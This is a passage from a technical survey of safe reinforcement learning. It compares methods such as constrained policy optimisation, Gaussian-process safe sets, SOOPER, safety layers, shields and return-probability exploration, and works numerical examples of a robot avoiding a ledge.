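To build L, the agent needs a baseline policy that stays within the limit. Suppose the baseline takes 20 steps on average to cross the platform, with an expected cost of 1, and the limit is 5. Spread over 20 steps, the spare 4 units allow an extra 0.2 per step. L(s) is the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.2 for each remaining step, which gives 1 + 4 = 5 at the start. In every state, the new policy's expected cost, measured with L, may exceed the baseline's by up to 0.2. If a shortcut would exceed the baseline's expected cost by 1, the robot may take it with at most 20 per cent probability. The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next update, and the agent recalculates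 L.

If the agent knows the transition probabilities, every policy in this sequence stays within the limit and no update lowers the return. This is stronger than CPO's guarantee, which permits a bounded violation. But the best policy may lie outside the permitted set. Chow and colleagues prove that the set contains an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy. In their experiments, where episodes last up to 200 steps and the limit is 5, the baseline would have to be within a total variation distance of about 0.00006 of an optimal policy in every state, even if the baseline had no cost. They acknowledge that their practical algorithms aren't guaranteed to reach the optimum.

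Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles, where a move went in a random direction 5 per cent of the time. With a known model, the version based on policy iteration stayed within the limit at every obstacle density tested, whereas the Lagrangian method began to exceed the limit as obstacles became more common. The versions with neural networks started from a randomised policy and first had to find a safe one. After that, every policy stayed safe. They show this as curves and do not count violations. For these versions, the proof holds only to the extent that the networks' errors are small.

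### Expanding a safe set along a line

Some dangers depend only on the robot's position, and the robot can measure them as it moves. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model suited to such dangers. For every position, it gives a predicted value and a standard deviation, which is small near measured positions and grows with distance from them.

Suppose the platform's surface varies, and let h be the margin of grip at each position along a line. A position is safe if h is zero or more. Before any measurement, the model predicts h = 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. In the model, the values at two positions x metres apart have a correlation of e^(−x²/8), so grip changes gradually. The robot may enter a position only if the lower bound, which is the prediction minus two standard deviations, is at least zero. It starts at position 0, which the designer knows to be safe, and measures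 h = 1.5 there with a precise sensor. The table gives the lower bound for the next three positions as the robot advances.

| Position | After measuring at 0 | After measuring at 0 and 1 | After measuring at 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.38 | measured: 1.2 | measured: 1.2 |
| 2 m | −0.68 | 0.13 | measured: 0.6 |
| 3 m | −1.40 | −1.01 | −0.36 |

At first only position 1 qualifies, so the robot goes there and measures 1.2. This raises the lower bound for position 2 above zero, so position 2 joins the safe set. The robot moves there and measures 0.6. For position 3 the model now predicts 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The true value could easily be positive, but the lower bound is negative, so the expansion stops. The robot will never measure the surface from 4 metres onwards, even if it is good again there.

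Certifying each step as safe depends mostly on the assumption that grip changes gradually. If grip varied twice as quickly over distance, the lower bound for position 1 after the first measurement would be −0.68, and the robot could not leave its starting point. If the designer wrongly assumes the smoother surface, the robot will treat ground as safe without evidence and walk onto it.

Two standard deviations are also too few for a proof. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a rigorous multiplier that grows with the amount the measurements can reveal and with an assumed bound on the unknown function's complexity. Moderate values of these two quantities give a multiplier of about 5.2, which would also keep the robot at position 0.

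Engineers first used safe sets of this kind to tune a few controller settings on real machines. Each candidate setting is a point, and the measured quantity is its performance. In 2016, Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause extended the method to agents that move between states. Such an agent must be able to reach each safe state and return from it through other safe states. Without the return requirement, a robot could slide down a safe slope into a safe hollow and get stuck.

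### Caution based on a learned model

When danger depends on speed or on a series of actions, the agent needs a model of how the system moves, because measuring each position is not enough. ActSafe, which Yarden As and colleagues published in 2025, learns such a model and estimates its uncertainty. It allows only policies whose expected cost would stay within the limit under the worst model that fits the data. For the first few episodes, it ignores the reward and chooses the permitted policy that should reveal most about the dynamics. As the model improves, more policies become permissible, and the agent then switches to maximising the reward.

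ActSafe must start with a model whose uncertainty range contains the true dynamics, and with at least one policy that is safe under every model in that range. Its theorem then guarantees that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability, and that the final policy is nearly optimal. The guarantee does not cover the reward earned during learning, which can be very low in the first phase.

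**Handing over to a conservative policy.** SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, explores and earns reward at the same time. The designer supplies a conservative policy, for example one trained in a simulator with extra caution. Before each action, the agent adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to the expected cost of taking the proposed action and following the conservative policy from then on. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the conservative policy chooses the action.

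Suppose the cost limit is 1, γ is 0.99, and the robot has incurred a cost of 0.3 after 20 steps. It proposes a move after which the conservative policy would incur a further 0.6. Discounted over 20 steps, that is 0.49, so the total is 0.79 and the robot can make the move. SOOPER also adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the move led onto unfamiliar ground and the penalty were 0.4, the 0.6 would rise to 1.0 before discounting, the total would be 1.12, and the conservative policy would take over.

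The agent trains its own policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. If an action there would trigger a handover, the simulated run ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have collected from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers whenever it can do better alone. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs on two tasks because it could not learn that its actions were triggering handovers.

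If the model's uncertainty estimates are correct and the conservative policy is safe under every plausible model, then with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. But the proof requires a very large penalty. For a system with four state variables, γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1, random disturbances of 0.1 and a confidence multiplier of 2, the formula gives a penalty of 5,940 per unit of model uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.0001 at every step would add 59 to the predicted cost, and the agent would almost never choose its own actions. In the experiments, the penalty is a hyperparameter, and uncertainty is measured by the disagreement among several neural networks.

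With those settings, SOOPER kept the highest cost recorded during training within the limit on all five simulated tasks in the main test. Each cost was an average over 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may have exceeded the limit. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the conservative policy's reward over five runs and kept its own average cost within the limit.

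Vignola and colleagues replace the penalty with a more direct check. Their algorithm, SBSRL, randomly samples versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below the limit, minus a small margin, in every version. With enough versions, at least one is probably close to the real system, in which case a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in reality.

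The theorem can require far more versions than the 30 used in the experiments. Suppose the system has two state variables, the designer's bound on the complexity of the dynamics is 2, and a randomly drawn function for one variable has a chance of e⁻⁵ of staying close to the initial guess. For a failure probability of 0.05, the theorem then requires 3.6 million versions. With four state variables, it requires about 4 trillion.

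Thirty versions were nevertheless enough on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Vignola and colleagues compared three ways of drawing the versions, with five runs each. With two of these methods, no evaluation trajectory violated the limit. The third had no violations on the pendulum, but the reported mean and standard deviation imply that one run on the cart exceeded the limit of 1.5, by about 0.13 in its worst trajectory. These results are better evidence than an average cost because they cover individual trajectories. When the algorithm checked only the average model, it violated the limit on both tasks.

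SBSRL normally maximises the reward, but it requires each policy to pass through states where the model is uncertain enough to be worth visiting. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets this requirement. The theorem then guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal only among those the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. As on the line of positions, the agent cannot reach a better policy on the far side of a dangerous region.

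For the race car, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, to which the theorem does not apply. They measured the energy the car lost in collisions and set a limit that allowed minor contact with the tyres. SBSRL kept the average energy lost within this limit over 75 episodes in three runs. The version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

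### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning*, by Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), uses the strictest rule in this group. The agent collects all its data with a fixed behaviour policy that stays within a safe set, and the policy it is learning never controls the system during training. The behaviour policy can be a hand-written controller with added randomness, or the algorithm can learn from a dataset of safe trajectories. The behaviour policy must vary its actions enough for the agent to discover better combinations, but it need not perform well itself.

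An agent that has never seen an accident has no data showing that some actions are bad. Lim and colleagues therefore penalise the KL divergence from the behaviour policy when they estimate values. The final policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

π_b(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

where π_b is the behaviour policy with a small extra probability on every action, and λ sets how closely the agent sticks to it.

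That small extra probability can make the agent unsafe after training. Suppose a state has three safe actions and a fatal one that leads over the ledge. The behaviour policy never takes the fatal action, so its estimated value stays at the initial zero, and its probability in π_b is 0.01. If the safe actions have values around 5 and λ = 1, the final policy takes the fatal action less than once in 10,000 times. But if every step costs something and the safe actions have values around −5, the fatal action has the highest estimated value, and the final policy takes it 60 per cent of the time. On FrozenLake, one of the two test environments, the agent earns a reward for reaching the goal, so this problem does not arise there.

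Safety during training depends entirely on the behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues call the assumption that it stays in the safe set "primarily conceptual" and allow a small probability of unsafe states in practice. They do not report how often it entered unsafe states. On FrozenLake, the learned policy succeeded more often than the behaviour policy. On CartPole, another pole-balancing task, the learned policy did well in four of the six settings. In the other two, it was too cautious and balanced the pole poorly. In those settings, the algorithm had to infer the behaviour policy from data and choose from a continuous range of actions.

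### Correcting an action before the robot takes it

Methods that correct single actions leave the learning algorithm almost unchanged. The simplest is the *safety layer*, which Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018. Let c(s) be a measured quantity that has to stay at or below C, such as how far the robot has moved towards the ledge. From recorded data, a neural network learns how strongly each motor command affects this quantity. The prediction for the next step is c(s) + g(s)ᵀa, where a is the action and g(s) is the network's output. The layer then finds the action closest to the proposed one for which the prediction stays within the limit:

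a_safe = a − max(0, [c(s) + g(s)ᵀa − C] / ‖g(s)‖²) × g(s).

Suppose the ledge is at 1 metre, the limit is 0.9 and the robot is at 0.8. It has two motor commands with g = (0.3, 0.1), and the policy proposes a = (1, 0.5). The predicted position is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.15, which exceeds the limit by 0.25. Dividing by ‖g‖² = 0.1 gives 2.5, so the layer subtracts 2.5 × (0.3, 0.1) and the robot carries out (0.25, 0.25). This brings the predicted position to 0.9. If the proposed action had kept the robot within the limit, the layer would not have changed it.

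The designer must know which quantities to limit and have data from which the network can learn g. The formula is exact if the prediction is exact, only one limit requires correction at a time and the motors can carry out the corrected command. Dalal and colleagues reported no violations during training on their simulated tasks, where penalties in the reward had failed to prevent them. However, the network had learned from an earlier dataset of random actions, and the count excludes any violations during that recording.

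A correct one-step prediction can still come too late. If the robot is at 0.8 metres and on course to move another 0.3 in the next step, and braking can shorten that by only 0.1, it will reach the ledge whatever the layer does, because it didn't slow down earlier.

**Safety critics.** Conservative Safety Critics, published by Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues in 2021, uses a critic to screen each proposed action by the estimated probability that it will eventually lead to a failure. Training raises the estimates for the policy's own proposals, so the critic tends to overestimate risk. The paper proves a bound on the probability of failure at each round of learning, with an allowance for estimation error. In the experiments, agents failed far less often during training than with earlier methods.

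They still had some failures because, as Lim and colleagues note, a critic has to learn from unsafe transitions. The method needs less prior knowledge than a safety layer or a shield, but the agent has to learn the rest through accidents, unless the unsafe transitions come from a simulator or old records.

**Advantage-based intervention.** SAILR, which Nolan Wagener, Byron Boots and Ching-An Cheng proposed in 2021, compares each action with what a backup policy would do. The backup might simply brake. If the proposed action's cost advantage over the backup is greater than a threshold η, the backup takes over. The performance-difference identity shows what this achieves. Every action that the robot carries out adds at most η to the backup's expected cost, so whatever the learning policy proposes,

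J_C ≤ J_C(backup) + η/(1−γ).

Suppose a fall costs 1 and ends the run, the backup policy's expected cost is 0.001, and γ is 0.99. With η = 0.0001, the bound is 0.011. With η = 0.01, it is about 1, which does not rule out a fall in every run. Errors in the estimated advantages affect the bound in the same way as η, so an error of 0.001 can add 0.1 to the expected cost. Estimating an advantage that precisely for a rare event requires a lot of data about the backup policy.

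SAILR ends the training episode and penalises the agent whenever the backup intervenes, so that the final policy can run without it. Wagener and colleagues found far fewer violations during training than with standard constrained methods. Wendl and colleagues object that the guarantee for the final policy depends on interventions becoming rare, and that nobody has stated conditions under which they will.

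The backup also affects how fast the agent learns. Wendl and colleagues trained a policy to reach a target in a simulated navigation task, then halved the size of the target and let the agent continue learning. With a braking backup, the agent respected the cost limit but discovered nothing about where the target was while braking, so it learned more slowly than SOOPER, which could fall back on the earlier policy.

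**Shields.** The shield that Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described for reinforcement learning in 2018 blocks every action that, according to a model of the system, could lead to a state with no safe way out. The probabilistic shield that Galesloot and colleagues later added to SPIBB is less strict because it permits actions with a limited risk.

Suppose that in each step the robot can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step, and then moves at the new speed. If it brakes fully from a speed of 3, it slows to 2, 1 and then 0, and travels another 3 metres. So it must be more than 3 metres from the ledge at a speed of 3, and more than 1 metre away at a speed of 2. The robot is now 5 metres away at a speed of 2. If it speeds up to 3, it ends the step 2 metres from the ledge and can no longer stop in time, so the shield removes that action, which a check of the next position alone would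 have permitted. If it keeps its speed, it ends the step 3 metres away and can still stop, so the shield permits this.

If the model includes everything that can happen, the robot never goes over the ledge, however badly its policy performs. Methods that limit expected cost cannot give this state-wise guarantee. The designer has to supply the model, or at least the part that concerns safety, and the calculation has to cover every combination of position and speed. For a robot with many joints, this calculation usually requires a simplified model.

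### When the prior knowledge is wrong

All these guarantees depend on a model, critic or fallback policy that the agent starts with, and small errors in it can void them. In the shield example, if the robot keeps its speed and ends the step 3 metres from the ledge, the shield then permits only braking. If the brakes fail for one step, the robot moves to 1 metre from the ledge at a speed of 2, and its next step takes it to the edge even if the brakes work again. In the safety-layer example, if the motor commands have twice the effect that the network predicts, the corrected action moves the robot from 0.8 to 1.0 metres, which is also the edge.

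García and Fernández tested this kind of error with PI-SRL. The car learned its stored actions while random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 affected its steering. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.3, the same actions, which had never caused a collision before, led to repeated collisions even with the exploration noise σ at zero.

SOOPER did better in a similar test by Wendl and colleagues, who trained its conservative policies without disturbances and then added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1. It stayed within its cost limits on all five tasks, which they attribute to the policies being conservative enough to absorb the errors. The two results are compatible because SOOPER's conservative policies left a margin for changes in the environment that PI-SRL lacked. But the designer has to choose that margin before knowing how large the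 errors will be. In another test, SOOPER worked with three different gaps between simulator and reality, using a separate conservative policy trained with enough caution for each gap.

Defenders of these methods reply that some prior knowledge is unavoidable. Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without it "generally ill-posed", since no policy can count as safe if the dynamics could be anything. This is a good reply to the complaint that the methods make assumptions at all, and it applies equally to CPO and TRPO, which also need an acceptable first policy. But the assumptions may still be false for a particular robot, so it is more useful to compare methods by how well a designer can check what each one assumes.

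A fallback policy looks better in this respect than a bound on the complexity of unknown dynamics, because the designer can test it. If a fallback crosses the platform 3,000 times from the usual starting point without falling, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of falling on such a crossing is below 1 in 1,000. The complexity bound has no comparable test, even though the multiplier used to determine whether the robot may take its first step depends on it. During exploration, however, the fallback takes over wherever the learning policy has led the robot, perhaps beside the ledge and at speed. A designer who wants evidence about those takeovers has to test the fallback from such states.

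## How a cautiously updated policy can still reach unsafe states

A robot that learns through small policy updates can still go over a ledge. Small updates are meant to prevent this because, if the first policy is acceptable and no update makes it worse, every later policy is acceptable too. But these conditions are much harder to meet over a long run than at a single update.

### Small steps add up

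A trust region limits how far each update can move from the current policy, so small changes can add up over many updates. For a Gaussian policy with fixed noise σ, the usual KL divergence radius of 0.01 lets the mean action shift by 0.14σ per update, or 14σ after 100 updates in the same direction. The divergence grows with the square of the shift, so between the first and last policies it reaches 100, which is 10,000 times the radius.

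Suppose the policy chooses the robot's distance from the ledge with a standard deviation σ of 5 centimetres, and each update can bring the path only about 7 millimetres closer. If walking closer to the ledge brings more reward, the gradient points toward the ledge at every update. A robot that starts a metre away can then be 29 centimetres from the edge after 100 updates and reach it after 142. Updates in random directions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift after 100 of them would be 1.4σ, or 7 centimetres.

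An agent must move far from its first policy to learn much, but losses can add up along the way. The worst-case loss of 1,400 × m from *Constrained Policy Optimization* applies to each update separately. If m, the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state, is 0.001, each update may lose 1.4. A robot that starts with a return of 20 and needs at least 10 could fall short after eight updates, all within the bound. Eight such losses in a row are unlikely, because each update chooses the policy that looks best, but the theorem does not rule them out.

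CPO's violations of its cost limit do not accumulate in this way, as long as each constrained update has a solution and the agent's estimates are right. Suppose the limit is 1 fall in 100 crossings, but under the current policy the robot falls 3 times in 100 on average. About 19 per cent of the time, a batch of 100 crossings will include at most one fall, and CPO will treat the policy as within the limit. The next batch will probably correct that mistake. But if a faulty sensor misses half of all falls, later batches will repeat the error, and the robot can settle at twice the permitted rate.

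*ProSh* (2025) argues more broadly that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee of a safe update, even late in training. It proposes a shield that restricts the agent's actions. The resulting bound on cost during training depends only on the error of a learned backup critic, not on the size of the trust region.

Losses can also accumulate because the robot changes. Suppose motor wear lowers the return of any fixed policy by 0.1 between updates, and each update raises the return by 0.05. Each new policy is better than the previous one would be with the same motor wear, but the return still falls by a total of 10 after 200 updates.

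To stop this drift, the agent can compare each new policy with a fixed standard, such as a minimum return or a reference policy. Limiting the distance from a reference policy is restrictive. If total divergence is capped at 0.01, the robot's path can never move more than 7 millimetres from its original line. A minimum return leaves the robot freer, but the agent has to keep measuring its return. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 between crossings, each check takes about 1,500 crossings to estimate the average to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence.

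### Guarantees wear out

Papini and colleagues derive a guarantee for a gradient update that holds with probability 1−ω. If ω = 0.05 and the updates are independent, the chance that it holds for 100 updates in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. If the updates are not independent, the overall failure probability can only be bounded by adding up the failure probabilities of the individual updates, as with repeated deployment tests.

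Methods usually make errors less often than their guarantees allow. But at an error rate of 0.6 per cent per update, just above the rate in the Mountain Car test, the chance of completing 100 updates without an error is only about 55 per cent.

To protect a whole run, the agent has to make the later guarantees stricter. If the designer does not know the number of updates in advance, the agent can allow a failure probability of 6ω/(π²k²) at update k. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these allowances never add up to more than ω, however long the run lasts. But under Chebyshev's inequality, the number of trajectories per update is proportional to one over the failure probability, so it grows as k². The table continues the earlier example, in which a single update with ω = 0.05 and a gradient of length 1 needed 80,000 trajectories.

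| Update | Permitted failure probability | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 130,000 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 13 million |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 1.3 billion |

At ten seconds per trial, the hundredth update alone would take more than 400 years. Under this schedule, the exponential bound needs fewer trajectories than the other bound within a few dozen updates, but by then both need tens of millions per update.

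A different approach proves safety for the whole run at once. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the permitted failure probability equally among three events. If all three occur, every policy after an initial estimation phase is safe, so the total violation does not depend on how long training lasts. However, any policy the agent runs during the estimation phase may be unsafe.

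### A low average still allows accidents

Suppose every guarantee holds and the robot falls on 1 crossing in 1,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 100. Over 5,000 crossings, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the risk per crossing must be below about 1 in 97,000. Confirming such a low risk by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, would require about 290,000 crossings without a fall.

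Besides the accidents that an expected-cost limit deliberately permits, a limit on the average KL divergence can unintentionally allow new ones. Suppose the robot spends one step in a thousand at a spot beside the ledge, where it steps off with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the new policy always steps off there and is otherwise unchanged, the divergence at that spot is ln(10,000), or about 9.2. The average over all steps is about 0.0092, which is within the usual limit of 0.01. With 100 steps per crossing, the robot reaches the spot on about one crossing in ten, so a single permitted update can raise its risk from 1 fall in 100,000 crossings to about 1 in 10. The agent will make this change only if it overestimates the value of stepping off, but it has tried that action so rarely that it has almost no data to correct the estimate.

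One remedy is to limit the highest cost at any step of an episode instead of the total cost. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with an algorithm called SCPO, which adds the highest cost so far to the agent's state and counts only increases in that maximum. If the costs of four steps are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum, 0.7. Because the maximum is now a sum, the agent can estimate and limit it with much the same methods as CPO.

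The guarantee still applies to an average, the *expected* maximum cost. If a fall costs 1 and everything else costs nothing, the expected maximum is the probability of at least one fall per episode, so a limit of 0.01 still allows a fall in 1 episode out of 100. SCPO's theory also includes a safety margin of 2(H+1)ε√(δ/2), where H is the length of an episode and ε is the largest expected advantage in added cost. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 142ε. Even if the new policy has a predicted cost of zero, ε would have to be below 0.00007 to meet a limit of 0.01. With a limit of zero, ε would have to be zero. The practical version therefore needs a procedure for cases where no update meets the limit, as CPO does.

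### A rising return can mean more accidents

Monotonic improvement protects the robot only if the reward reflects the danger. *MC-CPO* (2026) gives an example from tutoring software, where the return measures student engagement. An unconstrained agent reached a return of 0.999, close to the maximum, while violating the teaching constraints in nearly every episode. With the constraints, the return settled at 0.600, matching the theoretical prediction for a safe policy, and violations stayed near zero after an initial period.

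In the robot simulations of *CAPSULE* (2026), the Lagrangian version of TRPO had the most violations on the Hopper task, and it earned higher rewards because it did not keep to the constraints. The rules for ending an episode also affect the number of violations. On HalfCheetah, the episode continued after the robot toppled or exceeded its speed limit, so agents could keep collecting reward while violations accumulated. Ending an episode when the robot falls implicitly penalizes the fall, because the robot loses the reward it could still have earned.

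A large explicit penalty limits how often accidents can happen. Suppose a robot starts on the long route with a return of 6 and no falls, and no policy can earn more than 10 before penalties. If the return never drops below 6, penalties can average at most 4 per crossing. A penalty of 200 per fall therefore limits falls to at most 2 crossings in 100, and a penalty of 4,000 limits them to at most 1 in 1,000.

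A larger penalty makes guaranteed learning much slower. The guaranteed step size is inversely proportional to the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and the variance bound that sets the batch size grows with the square of that value. Raising the penalty from 200 to 4,000 makes the steps 20 times smaller and, for the same gradient, the batches 400 times larger. A separate cost limit avoids this trade-off, but it again allows accidents as long as the average cost stays within the limit.

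### States with no way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the usual assumption of ergodicity with the requirement that, if someone recalls the robot at a random moment, some return policy can bring it home with at least a chosen probability p. A helicopter, for example, must still be able to land safely whenever the operator ends the experiment.

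They show why three simpler definitions fail:

- **Marking each state as safe or unsafe.** Safety can depend on how often the robot visits a state. If a plank breaks on one crossing in ten, a robot that crosses it twice gets back with a probability of 81 per cent, while one that crosses it 30 times gets back with a probability of only 4 per cent.
- **Requiring that some way back exists.** The robot may know that one of two paths leads home without knowing which. If it cannot retreat from the wrong one, it has only an even chance of getting back.
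- **Planning with the average model.** Suppose a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts succeed with a probability of 99.9 per cent. In reality, the robot is trapped half the time.

Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the dynamics are uncertain, which gives a lower bound on the probability of getting home. The agent first finds the best return policy, then looks for the most informative outward route that still meets the stricter condition. Because the bound is cautious, it can overstate the risk of getting stuck, and in one of their grid examples it doubled the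 estimate.

The method was tested on a map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, and how long it took to plan each step.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
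|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Planning with the average model did just as badly, even with a required probability of 0.98. In this case safety helped exploration, but it required up to seven times as much computation per step. A required probability of 1 was no longer possible.

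The permitted risk can also accumulate, because each time the algorithm plans, it treats the robot's current position as its new home. If 35 successive plans each used the full 2 per cent, the chance of still being able to return to the original starting point could fall to about 49 per cent.

To explore safely, an agent must be able to reach a state safely and return from it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) used Martian terrain to test a method that requires both. The method explored more than 80 per cent of the area that the rover could safely reach. Without the return requirement, the rover quickly reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only whether the rover could return treated every state as reachable and explored unsafely.

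#### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that strong asymptotic optimality, a common goal for learning agents, leads to disaster in dangerous environments. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment a computer could simulate, it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Even an agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard by doing as well as the trap allows.

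The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing most of its other abilities.

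The proof starts by supposing that the agent tries some sequence of actions only a finite number of times. In another possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would miss this reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment. To be optimal there too, it must keep trying every sequence, including the dangerous ones, for as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If each dangerous attempt has at least a 0.001 probability of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 0.7 per cent and falls towards zero with further attempts.

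The theorem does not apply to TRPO or CPO, which are not guaranteed to find the best behaviour in every possible environment. An agent can avoid the outcome in the theorem by giving up that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always earn 0.5 per step from one action. A second action earns nothing at first but may start to yield 1 per step at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stop exploring, though it may then miss a large reward forever.

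Fixed exploration noise creates a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a robot walks far enough from the ledge that only a random command of more than 5σ would send it over. The chance of such a command is about 1 in 3.5 million per step. Over 5,000 crossings of 100 steps each, this adds up to about 13 per cent, even if the policy never changes again. Cutting off the noise at 3σ removes this risk but also prevents the robot from exploring actions beyond that range.

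Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose the action whenever it explores. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. The designer must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the accident to be avoided, but the mentor need not be an expert. The theoretical agent reasons over all computable environments, which no real machine can do, so the experiment used an approximation in a simple environment with a trap.

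### What the agent has to know beforehand

In the introduction to *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. They give no proof or citation there, but a short argument supports the claim. Suppose a robot must go left or right, and one of the moves takes it over a ledge, but it has no information about which. If it goes left with probability q, it falls with probability q when the ledge is on the left and 1 − q when the ledge is on the right, so in at least one of these cases the risk is 50 per cent or more.

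This argument holds only if safety is *hard*, meaning that no accident is acceptable, if it is required from the first step in every world the robot considers possible, and if the robot has to move. If the robot knows that standing still is safe, it can avoid the ledge forever, although it then learns nothing about the other two actions. But this is already knowledge of the dynamics. The claim is therefore correct if "prior knowledge" includes such facts, and wrong if it means that the designer must know the equations of motion.

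Limits on expected cost raise a similar problem. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no agent can both stay safe with high probability and reduce its average shortfall in reward to zero. The result holds even for simple problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a few options. The paper assumes that the agent knows a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and argues that many applications have one because doing nothing often violates no constraint.

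*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines how much it helps to know a strictly safe policy. An agent that knows one can keep every policy it uses within the cost limit with high probability. Its total shortfall in reward over K episodes grows roughly as √K, so the average per episode approaches zero. If a strictly safe policy exists but the agent does not know it, the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts.

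The known policy must be *strictly* safe, with an expected cost below the limit, to leave room for exploration. Suppose the limit is 1, the known policy has an expected cost of 0.2, and no policy can have a cost above 10. Before each episode, the agent can choose a completely unknown policy with a probability of 8 per cent and the known policy otherwise, because the expected cost is then at most 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.984. If the known policy had an expected cost of exactly 1, the agent could not try anything that might have a higher cost. A hard state-wise constraint also leaves no room for this kind of exploration, because it forbids even a small chance of an accident.

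State-wise safety therefore requires information about individual actions. *Learn With Imagination* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator that predicts the next state for any action. Its algorithm, S-3PO, doesn't need the simulator's equations. Before each step, S-3PO checks the proposed action in the simulator and, if the action fails a safety test, replaces it with the nearest one that passes.

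S-3PO makes up for the missing experience of unsafe actions with an "imaginary" cost, which measures how much worse the proposed action would have been than the corrected one. A trust-region update then drives this cost towards zero, so that the policy can eventually do without the simulator. Li and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe region during training, assuming that the simulator is exactly right, the dynamics are deterministic, and the designer has specified which states are safe. After training, the policy on its own is safe only in expectation.

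Safety claims are weaker when the model is learned from data. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) aims for no violations during training by predicting a region that should contain the next state, but it explicitly does not offer a complete formal guarantee. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls perfect safety impractical when the dynamics are unknown and instead verifies that a policy is safe with a chosen probability over a fixed number of steps. The survey of state-wise methods by Zhao and colleagues finds across the field that stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees but are hard to meet for complicated machines such as humanoid robots.

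| What the agent has at the start | What it can guarantee during training | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only a signal after each failure | At best, a limited probability of failure | It learns about danger through failures |
| A strictly safe policy exists but is unknown | A bounded total violation of an expected-cost limit | Early policies may exceed the limit |
| A known strictly safe policy | No policy above the expected-cost limit, with high probability | Individual accidents |
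| An exact simulator and a specified safe region | No unsafe state | The simulator may be wrong |

### Violations counted over all of training

How many failures an agent needs when it starts with almost no knowledge is partly an empirical question. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the agent only a signal that a catastrophic failure has occurred, and they write that it then cannot avoid every failure. They compare their method with CPO and others on simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs.

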